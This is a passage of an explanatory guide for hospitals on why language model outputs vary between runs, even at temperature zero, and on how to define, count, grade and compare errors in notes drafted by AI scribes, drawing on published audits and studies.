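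Two other settings limit which tokens the software can pick. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, according to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the software would drop dose C, because A and B already add up to 92%.

Some products also let the user fix the random seed, so that the software makes the same random draws on every run. This should produce the same answer if the probabilities are identical each time, but they often differ between runs.

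### Why temperature zero still varies

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 back to 1000 at every step, and the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair still gives 1000, but the second gives 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. Many models use a number format called BF16, which has about this much precision, and each token they write takes billions of calculations.

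The order changes because a server groups waiting requests from many users into a batch. It does this because models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are efficient only when they have plenty of work. The size of the batch rises and falls with traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone in its batch, the GPU splits the sum between two of its processing units and adds the numbers in pairs. When the batch holds four requests, both units have enough work without splitting a sum, so each adds a whole sum from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1010 on a quiet server and 1000 on a busy one.

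Other users' requests can change the answer to a prompt by affecting the order in which the server adds numbers, though their text does not leak into the answer this way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that the popular explanation, that a GPU's many parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. One large multiplication repeated 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also produce the same outputs, but it appears random to each user because no user controls what the others send.

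These rounding differences are usually too small to change the text, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can swap first and second place. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded such a swap between two runs of the same question under greedy decoding. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software therefore wrote a different word in each run, and the model continued from different text after that.

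In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how the texts diverge after a swap. They sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then sent them again at a rate of six per second, so the server grouped them. Each output was 512 tokens long. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference and hardly any immediately after it. Counting matching tokens overstates the change in meaning, because one extra word shifts every later token out of position.

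### 1,000 runs, 80 different answers

Thinking Machines Lab also tested the whole process by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city. The researchers then replaced the standard calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, because the prompt, model and temperature stayed the same.

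Even rare swaps make long texts hard to reproduce. If each token had, for illustration, a 0.5% chance of differing from a reference run, a whole 300-token note would match about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). The figure would be about 90% for a 20-token answer about a dose and below 1% for a 1,000-token discharge summary. This calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to differ, whereas real swaps cluster at near-ties. The long matching stretches that Gond and colleagues found suggest a lower rate for their model. At 0.1% per token, about 74% of the 300-token notes would match. Short answers will still repeat more often than long drafts, so a vendor who demonstrates repeatability with one-line questions has provided little evidence about clinic letters.

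A model's wording can change while its answer stays the same. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load, using greedy decoding throughout. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. These figures do not carry over to clinical notes, because mathematics problems have one short answer that a program can check, but they show how often the wording can change without affecting the answer.

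Batch size is one of several hardware conditions that affect the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The contest has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With FP32, which uses twice as many bits per number, the standard deviation fell to zero on the contest and to 0.12 points on the larger set.

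DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before answering. The two reasoning models' outputs varied more than those of the two ordinary models, probably because longer texts contain more near-ties between possible next tokens. Many current products use reasoning models but don't show the reasoning, so a short answer may follow thousands of hidden tokens.

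### The cost of identical outputs

A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in its batch. Such a calculation has to add numbers in the same order during quiet and busy periods, so it cannot always use the fastest order. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to process 1,000 short requests with standard software, 55 seconds with the batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one part of that version.

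Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, soon added deterministic modes based on this idea. These modes can be much slower. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with 11 simultaneous requests in SGLang's normal mode. When one of the 11 required a deterministic output, the whole batch had to run in the slower mode, and the rate fell to about 415. Zhao and colleagues reported losses of up to 74% of a server's capacity.

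Later designs recover much of that speed:

- *LLM-42* (January 2026) writes tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in groups of fixed size and rewrites the text from the first mismatch. Only requests that need a repeatable output pay for the check.
- *CoRun* (August 2026) processes each prompt separately and then fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant calculation.
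- *Detent* (November 2026) keeps the fast calculations and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects the choice between them. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard software, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes.

If *Detent*'s figures hold up in commercial services, speed will no longer be a good reason for a vendor to refuse a hospital that wants repeatable outputs.

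A deterministic mode may not make a model's output fully repeatable. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang, each with two versions of a central calculation. They changed the batch, the way the server divided a long prompt, and whether it reused stored work, then compared the token scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations of mode and calculation matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every type of test, and one of vLLM's combinations matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons where the batch changed. A mismatch in the scores may not change the text, but it means the mode cannot guarantee identical text. A vendor who relies on such a mode should show test results for the model it sells.

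The guarantee described by Zhao and colleagues does not cover changes in hardware, software version, number format or the number of GPUs that share a model. A vendor that moves its service to newer GPUs can therefore change the outputs without changing the model.

### Changes outside the arithmetic

Much of what staff experience as inconsistency arises because the prompt, the model or the settings changed without their knowledge.

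The model may change. Vendors often offer a general model name and route requests for it to a particular version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". A vendor can later switch the general name to a newer version, and the hospital's software will keep working with no visible sign of the change.

Asking for an exact version prevents this, but only until the vendor retires that version. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on September 30 that a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be retired on November 30. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page lists a release date of July 21, 2026 and a retirement date of November 19, less than four months later, on Google's enterprise platform. If a hospital takes six months to approve a tool, the version it tested could be retired before the approval is complete.

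Users sometimes suspect a silent update when there was none. When people complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that the model file "never changes" and that the company had not changed the temperature. That may well have been true, but batching and random sampling would still have varied the answers. A fixed model file also does not rule out changes in the software that other companies place between the model and the user.

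Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a fault in Agno's software for building AI agents. The code treated a temperature of 0 as if the developer had left the setting blank, so Claude ran at its default temperature, near 1. In the dosing example, dose A would have appeared in 57% of answers instead of all of them. Agno corrected the fault in May 2026. A month later OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, began forwarding a setting it had previously ignored, which controls how much effort Claude spends on reasoning. Customers who had already chosen an effort level could therefore see different answers without changing anything.

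In tools that use retrieval, the model can receive different passages even when the clinician types the same question. This can happen when someone adds a new guideline to the collection, the search software starts ranking documents differently, or the permitted sources change. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic's service for running agents began omitting web search results from sites that customers who restrict network access had not approved. That is a sensible safeguard, but an answer that had relied on one of those sites could change suddenly.

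Earlier conversation also becomes part of the prompt. If a tester asks the same question twice in one chat, the second prompt contains the first question and its answer. The model may then repeat itself, which would make the tool look more consistent than it is. Some chatbots also carry notes from previous chats into new ones, so two clinicians who type the same words can send different prompts. A fair repeat test needs a new conversation with any memory feature switched off.

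Finally, many newer models no longer let users set the temperature. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets a temperature other than the default, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can do the same. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted a similar error from GPT-5, which accepted only a value of 1. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) say that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores any custom value. Ignoring the value is worse for a hospital than returning an error, because the request succeeds and the tester may record a temperature of zero that the model never used.

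Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests controlling the output by adjusting the amount of reasoning or fixing the answer format. A format with set fields for drug, dose and frequency makes runs easier to compare, but the dose can still differ between runs.

### What a hospital can control

Most hospitals buy a product that runs on someone else's servers. A few run an open-weight model on their own servers, which gives them far more control but means they have to maintain it.

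| Cause of variation | Product on a vendor's servers | Model on the hospital's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Only if both the model and the product offer a temperature setting | Yes |
| Batch size and hardware | No, but the contract can ask for deterministic serving | Yes, at some cost in speed |
| Model version | Partly: the contract can name an exact version until it retires | Yes |
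| Reference texts | Partly: the hospital can ask for a dated collection and notice of changes | Yes |
| Software between user and model | Partly: the contract can require notice of changes | Yes |
| Earlier conversation | Usually: staff can start a new conversation for each question | Yes |

A hospital can often record the causes of variation that it cannot control. The useful details are the exact model version, the full prompt including any retrieved passages, the settings that reached the model, and the time. If an answer changes, an investigator can use this record to tell whether the inputs changed, and to distinguish the retirement of a model version from a near-tie between possible next words that was resolved differently.

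Deterministic serving makes a faulty draft much easier to investigate, because rerunning the saved prompt on the same setup reproduces the draft exactly. It also lets a tester compare two versions of a system prompt without wondering whether chance explains the difference.

### Wrong every time

Making a model deterministic does not make it more accurate. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of deterministic output does not require the output to be correct. In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote exactly the same text at all three levels of load when run in SGLang's deterministic mode, so it scored 93.63% and got the same 84 problems wrong each time. With standard software, its answers varied but its scores were practically the same, between 93.71% and 94.01%.

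A consistent error is also harder to notice. Suppose dose B in the earlier example is correct. At a temperature of 1, a tester who asks five times has about a 93% chance of seeing at least two different doses, which should prompt a closer look. At a temperature of 0 on a deterministic server, the tester sees only dose A.

Variation between runs carries information about how close the model's choices were in probability. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested uses this information by withholding an answer when two runs disagree. With a fully deterministic model and an unchanged prompt, the runs would always agree, so the safeguard would never withhold a wrong answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues in its subtitle that "deterministic inference kills", but that is too strong for a hospital that has to reconstruct how an error reached a patient's record.

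## Defining and counting errors in drafted clinical notes

The measured error rate of an AI scribe depends on both the product and how the testers count errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes in August 2026 and found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. When they rechecked a sample, changing only the instruction to a more lenient one, they found at least one error in almost every note. The audit is a good worked example because they published their prompts and findings, though some of its choices are open to question.

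A tester has to choose the consultations, a source of truth, and a unit of count, define the types and grades of error, instruct the reviewers, check that they agree, and report an interval. It is best to settle all of this before reading any notes, because people tend to bend definitions once they see the results.

In the audit, AI models did most of the reviewing. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one type of error on each of eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then acted as judges, reading the whole note and transcript and trying to refute each of the 5,898. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. The judges upheld 618. Finding and checking the errors cost about $530 in model fees.

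### Choose the consultations

Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations, none with a real patient. UK primary care clinicians saw actors in 57, and another 45 were simulated US outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Three scribe products, which the team calls Scribes A, B and C, wrote 565 notes. Scribe A wrote about half of these because the team ran it with two note templates.

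The error rate varied greatly with the source. At least one error appeared in 43.4% of notes from the UK recordings, 28.3% from the US visits, 18.3% from the scenarios with planted details and 13.5% from the remaining ten. The overall rate of 31.3% therefore depends on this mix of sources. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, found similar variation when they ran seven scribes on eight acted consultations. The median note had five errors for a skin rash and none for a headache. The doctor in the headache case gave a clear diagnosis and plan, whereas the rash remained unexplained and needed tests.

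A hospital should therefore sample its own mix of consultations and report the error rate for each type separately. If it adds deliberately difficult recordings, it should exclude them from the overall rate.

A fair comparison also requires giving every product the same input. Scribes B and C received audio recordings, but Scribe A received typed transcripts, so it could not make speech-recognition errors. A smaller share of its notes had errors (21.3%, against 40.4% and 42.3%), but nobody can tell how much of that advantage came from the typed input. Fox and colleagues rightly decline to rank the products.

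### Fix the source of truth

Reviewers need something to check each statement against. For a scribe, this is usually a transcript that a person has corrected against the recording, as in Draper and colleagues' study. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis instead relied on memory to rate 356 of their own drafts, typically about four hours after the visit. A physician remembers things that no recording contains, such as how a joint looked, but after a full clinic may not notice that a detail is missing from the draft.

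Fox and colleagues' judges had only the transcript, and the scribes had no patient record either. This probably inflated the error rate. When a recording did not establish the patient's name or sex, the scribes often invented one. One note called a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand. The scribes also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. Without these two groups of errors, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. A scribe linked to the hospital's records would have the name and date. But 24.8% is not an estimate of its error rate, because the records could also prevent other errors or supply outdated facts.

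Testers check a discharge summary against the patient's record, which may be wrong or contradict itself. Clinicians copy text from one note to the next, and Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes was duplicated. A mistaken diagnosis can therefore appear in many entries and look well supported. Testers have to decide in advance which entry takes precedence, for example by using the latest pharmacy list to determine what the patient is taking.

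### Choose the unit of count

Fox and colleagues' results give very different figures depending on the unit.

| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Notes with at least one error | 177 of 565 (31.3%) |
| Findings per note | 618 ÷ 565 = 1.09 |
| Distinct errors per note | about 265 ÷ 565 = 0.47 |
| Possible errors upheld by the judges | 618 of 5,898 (10.5%) |

Findings outnumber distinct errors because several of the twelve passes could report the same mistake. The count of 265 distinct errors is an estimate, made by asking a model which findings a single correction would resolve. Another method gave between 352 and 529. Counting notes with errors avoids this duplication because each note counts once, however many passes report its error.

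Rates per sentence can look reassuringly low. Suppose that 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, the rate that Asgari and colleagues reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). If a note has 25 sentences and errors occur independently, the share of notes with at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 31%

If a product hallucinates in just under 1.5% of sentences, about 31% of its notes would contain a hallucination, assuming 25 sentences per note and independent errors. The vendor could truthfully report either figure. But errors often cluster in difficult consultations, and if every affected note had three hallucinations, the same sentence rate would affect only about 12% of notes. The 31% matches Fox and colleagues' figure only by coincidence, since theirs includes omissions and the 25 sentences are an assumption.

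The share of notes with at least one error is the most useful main figure for deciding whether clinicians can safely sign drafts, because clinicians sign whole notes. But it counts a note with one error the same as a note with ten, and longer notes have more chances to contain an error. Testers should also report the number of distinct errors per note.

### Define the types of error

Fox and colleagues sorted their findings into four categories that earlier researchers had used. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) used the same four categories in a test of two products and is the source of the last example in the table.

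| Category | Example | Share of Fox's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The clinician prescribes up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note says 500 mg up to four times a day | 33.5% |
| Addition | The note of a telephone call records a physical examination | 29.3% |
| Omission | The clinician says the illness looks like gastroenteritis, and the note gives the advice but no diagnosis | 23.1% |
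| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The note dwells on steroid injections that have no bearing on the visit | 7.4% |

The keyword-matching program that sorted some of the findings could not classify the remaining 6.6%. Additions and most wrong outputs are hallucinations. Correct text under the wrong heading is not a hallucination, although it can still mislead a reader.

Allergies and medicines made up the largest group, with 111 findings from about 47 distinct errors. Besides the halved paracetamol dose, one note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took for period pain. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That record could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

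Two of the three products included physical examinations in their drafts of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the draft describes a rash under "physical examination". Fox and colleagues found such errors in ten consultations, but they did not know how many of the 142 were remote, so the error rate for remote consultations is unknown.

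A category for errors that fit nowhere else is worth keeping. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the splint as applied. The splint was not entirely invented, since the clinician had mentioned it, but the note presented a withdrawn decision as final. All eleven findings of this kind came from that one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

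### Grade how much each error matters

Fox and colleagues graded an error "critical" if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, "supporting" if it made the record worse without changing what happens next, and "peripheral" if it had no plausible consequence. They graded 476 of 617 findings, about three quarters, as critical. The importance filter and the judges had already removed most minor errors, so this proportion does not apply to scribe errors overall.

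Draper and colleagues kept the minor errors and had four doctors rate each one from 1 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fatal"), then averaged the ratings. The average was 4 or more for 18.8% of hallucinations, 17.6% of factual inaccuracies and only 5.3% of omissions. Yet omissions were so numerous that they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors. A vendor could defensibly call either hallucinations or omissions the greater danger, depending on whether it compared the proportion of each that was serious or the number of serious errors of each type.

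Some testers combine the grades into a single score, which requires them to decide how many small errors equal a large one. Draper and colleagues tried two versions. In the linear version, an error of severity w scores w, so one fatal error (severity 5) counts as much as two and a half negligible ones (severity 2). In the exponential version, it scores eʷ − e, so a fatal error scores 146 and a negligible one 4.67, and one fatal error counts as much as about 31 negligible ones. The exponential version is closer to how most clinicians would weigh a death, but no evidence establishes the exact ratio. Publishing the number of errors at each grade lets readers apply their own weights.

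Grades also need written examples. Taylor and colleagues left the 0-to-5 rating largely to each physician's judgement. One draft wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone, an error the physician rated 3. Another wrongly told the patient to continue the current metformin dose, and that error received a 5. Each rating may have made sense for that patient, but a reader cannot tell whether a second physician would have agreed. By these ratings, 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that posed a serious risk if left uncorrected.

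### Write the reviewer's instruction

The audit's most important result came from an experiment with the judges' instructions. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 reassess 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction, keeping the model, settings, notes and transcripts the same. The original instruction was to refute an error "if at all defensible" and to reject it when uncertain. The lenient one was to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

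| Reviewer | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 to break ties, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction changed 902 of Claude Opus 5's verdicts from rejected to upheld and none from upheld to rejected. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction affected the share upheld less, but still doubled the share of notes with an error. A vendor could report errors in 28% of notes and a hospital could find them in 97%, even if both reviewed the same notes.

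The instruction affected some types of error much more than others. For text under the wrong heading, the share upheld rose from 4.3% under the strict instruction to 88.5% under the lenient one, because such text is worth correcting but easy to defend. The instruction also changed how the products compared. The share of possible errors upheld for the worst product was 4.5 times that for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times under the lenient one, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. A ranking is therefore much more reliable if it is the same under both instructions.

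Neither figure is the true error rate, but the clinicians who checked the results leaned towards the lenient one. Fox, a physician, judged 20 of 21 randomly chosen findings genuine without knowing which ones the judges had upheld. An outside clinician checked 12 others and upheld them all. Among these were 13 findings that the judges had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians called all 13 genuine. The 31.3% is therefore better read as a low count than as a best estimate.

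These checks covered only 33 of the 618 findings, and the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. The testers planted no false errors among the items, so nobody knows whether the clinicians would have rejected one. Fox also designed the audit, wrote the severity grades, and works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and so benefits when buyers worry about how vendors measure errors. Outsiders can rerun the published method on any product they can access, but they cannot recheck these notes because the team withheld the text and the products' names.

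Fox and colleagues cite work for a documentation vendor in which Vachhani and colleagues found the same kind of effect by changing a single rule. Treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported reduced the share of notes with a hallucination from 35.2% to 9.1%. For example, if a doctor renews a patient's inhaler and the draft adds "asthma", one reviewer will see a hallucination and another a sensible inference.

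The instruction should therefore answer at least these questions:

- Does a reasonable clinical inference count as supported?
- Does a fact count as present if it appears under the wrong heading?
- How important must a missing fact be before it counts as an omission?
- What should the reviewer do when unsure?

A tester who is unsure how strict to be can review the same sample both ways and report both rates.

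### Check that reviewers agree

Raw agreement can look high when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag five notes out of 100 but never the same ones. They agree on 90 of the notes, yet they have not agreed on a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the audit, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 86.2% of possible errors, but kappa was only 0.44 because both rejected most of them, which made chance agreement high.

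People may agree no more than models do. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a similar measure. Two clinicians should therefore review at least part of every sample separately. They can then discuss their disagreements and settle on a final count, as Biro and colleagues' reviewers did when they sorted errors by type, but the report should state how well they agreed before the discussion.

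An AI judge also needs to give consistent results when it is run again on the same notes. Fox and colleagues ran their judges once, using Claude Opus 5 at a temperature of 1, so they do not know how much a second run would change the figure of 618. Repeating the run on a small sample would be an easy way to find out.

### Report an interval

Fox and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 27.0% to 35.6% around their rate of 31.3%. To calculate it, they drew 142 consultations at random from their set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate, repeating this 10,000 times. They drew whole consultations because notes on the same conversation share its difficulties, such as mumbled speech, so three notes on one consultation provide less information than three notes on different consultations.

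Small samples give wide intervals. The 115-note sample had an error rate of 27.8% under the original judges, with an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. A test of that size can give a rough estimate of a product's error rate, but it cannot reliably distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points.

A test that finds no errors also needs a confidence interval. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester who finds no dangerous errors in 100 notes can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. A clinic that produces 1,000 notes a week could have about 30 notes with dangerous errors each week at that rate. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 notes with no dangerous errors.

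The rule assumes that the notes are independent and that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 100 notes is still consistent with a true error rate of about 6%.

### Why audits disagree about omissions

Most audits find that omissions are by far the most common error. Draper and colleagues put them at 83.8% of errors, and Biro and colleagues at 83% for one product and 54% for the other. Fox and colleagues cite two more studies that report 76.3% and 86.3%, but found only 23.1% themselves.

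The strictness of their judges explains much of the gap. The judges were instructed to reject anything debatable, which affected omissions more because whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of opinion, while an invented drug is easy to check. They upheld 24.6% of the possible inventions and only 6.1% of the possible omissions that the dedicated passes had proposed. If they had upheld omissions at the same rate as inventions, omissions would have been the largest category. AI judges also tend to miss omissions.

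The rule that a fact recorded elsewhere in the note does not count as omitted also contributed. When a model re-examined 40 rejected omissions, it attributed ten of the rejections to this rule. A clinician who prescribes after finding no allergy listed in the allergy section would probably call that an omission, even if the allergy appears elsewhere in the note. The size of this effect is uncertain because the sample is small and an earlier check of 15 rejections found no such cases.

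Real differences between products also matter. The 83% and the 54% in Biro and colleagues' study came from the same reviewers using the same method. The software's input can matter too. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that took medication histories from video made 46 errors in 2,160 items of information, and only ten were omissions. Video of the medicines makes omissions less likely, although this scribe still got some drug names and strengths wrong.

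A share of errors is a poor way to compare products. If a vendor halves its hallucinations and leaves its omissions unchanged, the omission share rises even though the product has improved. The share of notes with an omission does not have this problem. On that measure, Fox and colleagues' 15.4% is close to the 18% in Taylor and colleagues' pilot, where physicians reported anything missing that they would have written themselves. The methods differ so much that the similarity may be luck, but it suggests that the 23.1% reflects the audit's method more than unusually complete notes.

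### Compare with what clinicians write

An error rate is hard to act on without knowing how many errors clinicians make in their own notes. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so their audit cannot show whether scribes make records better or worse. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* cites an estimate that clinicians' notes contain on average at least one error and four omissions. Other researchers produced that estimate using different rules, so it is not comparable with the audit's 0.47 distinct errors per note.

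A fair comparison has the same reviewers judge both kinds of note without knowing which is which. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) did this for 97 real consultations in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. Reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Suki, which makes the AI scribe they tested, ran the study, and this result goes against its commercial interest. But the physicians wrote from recordings of patients they had never met, so their rate may be different in their own clinics.

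Reviewers can find hallucinations in physicians' notes partly because of how they define the term. In Foo, Tan and colleagues' *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (2026), reviewers marked down general practitioners for writing things they had not said aloud. One recorded a high body mass index when only weight had come up in the conversation. Another listed a liver function test after saying "let's get some blood tests done". The doctor knew which tests they meant to order, but an AI scribe that wrote the same line would be guessing. Reviewers could ask the doctor about such statements before counting them as errors.

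A hospital can use its doctors' existing discharge summaries as a baseline. For recent admissions, it can have the tool draft a summary from the same record, remove the labels and give both versions to the same reviewers. This compares the doctors' finished documents with the tool's unedited drafts, so a second comparison, using drafts that doctors have corrected at their usual speed, would come closer to what patients' records will contain.

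Notes drafted by AI scribes and by clinicians may contain the same number of errors but carry different risks. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, point out that an AI scribe does not get tired as a clinician does but may confidently invent a medication. Clinicians may be less ready to spot a kind of mistake that their colleagues rarely make, so the comparison should cover the types of error as well as the number.

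### Quality scales

Many studies score the whole note instead of counting errors. The most common scale is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), developed for notes written by physicians. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* describes how reviewers give a note 1 to 5 points each for being up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and consistent. Studies of scribes often drop "up to date" and add items for hallucination and bias, which makes ten items and a maximum score of 50.

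A total score can conceal a dangerous error. A note that is perfect except for a tenfold overdose might get 1 for accuracy and 5 for each of the other nine items, for a total of 46 out of 50. Palm and colleagues' reviewers gave the AI and physicians' notes nearly the same average score per item (4.20 and 4.25), although they found hallucinations in half again as many AI notes as physicians' notes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes scored slightly lower than the clinicians' notes for accuracy but higher overall (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40), because their better organization more than made up the difference.

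Results on this scale also conflict. Foo and colleagues found that four scribes averaged 40 to 45 points against 38 for the general practitioners, but with four consultations the difference could easily be chance. In a larger US study, 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. The clinicians scored higher on every visit, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* reports that the largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where clinicians scored 43.8 and scribes 20.3. NEJM Clinician reports that some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, with accents, background noise or masks. Unlike the US clinicians, Foo and colleagues' doctors had to type while seeing a patient, which probably made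 their notes worse.

Reviewers can also disagree about how to score a note. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two reviewers' PDQI-9 scores had a correlation of only 0.07. Foo and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when scores differ mostly because the notes differ, and near 0 when they differ mostly because the reviewers disagree. It was only 0.30 for freedom from hallucination, the most relevant item here, compared with 0.88 for thoroughness and 0.75 for accuracy.

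Some measures of agreement can be high even when reviewers disagree about which notes are worse. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of reviewers were always within one point of each other on hallucination, but kappa was 0. Scores can be this close simply because nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5. Palm and colleagues report "high" agreement on most items, using a statistic that compares reviewers with people who choose scores at random. If two reviewers give a note a 4 and a 5, the statistic is 0.75, which counts as high. A buyer who sees good agreement claimed should ask for kappa or the intraclass correlation.

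*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the PDQI-9 for summaries of long records. The resulting scale, the PDSQI-9, adds items for stigmatizing language and for citations that link each fact to the original note, and it comes with detailed scoring instructions. Seven trained physicians tested it on AI summaries that each covered three to five earlier notes, taking about ten minutes per summary. Their intraclass correlation was 0.867, far better than most results for the older scale.

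That figure probably overstates how well reviewers agree when they use the scale. At least half of the 200 summaries came from models that the researchers had told to make mistakes, and reviewers agree more easily when some summaries are terrible. The 0.867 is also for scores averaged over several reviewers. If each average covered five people, the figure for a single reviewer would be about 0.57. Several of the scale's developers work for Epic, which sells the records software that displays such summaries. The PDSQI-9 is still the better choice for record summaries if the hospital trains its reviewers and has more than one read each summary. This test did not cover notes drafted from conversations.

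Quality scales help show whether a draft is readable, well organized and short enough, but they are a poor substitute for counting errors. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from CHAI, a coalition that writes guidance on health AI, advises testers who compare AI summaries to report correctness, completeness and safety separately. A hospital that follows this advice can reject a tool for wrong doses even if its reviewers like everything else about the notes.

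## Testing answers to questions about medicines

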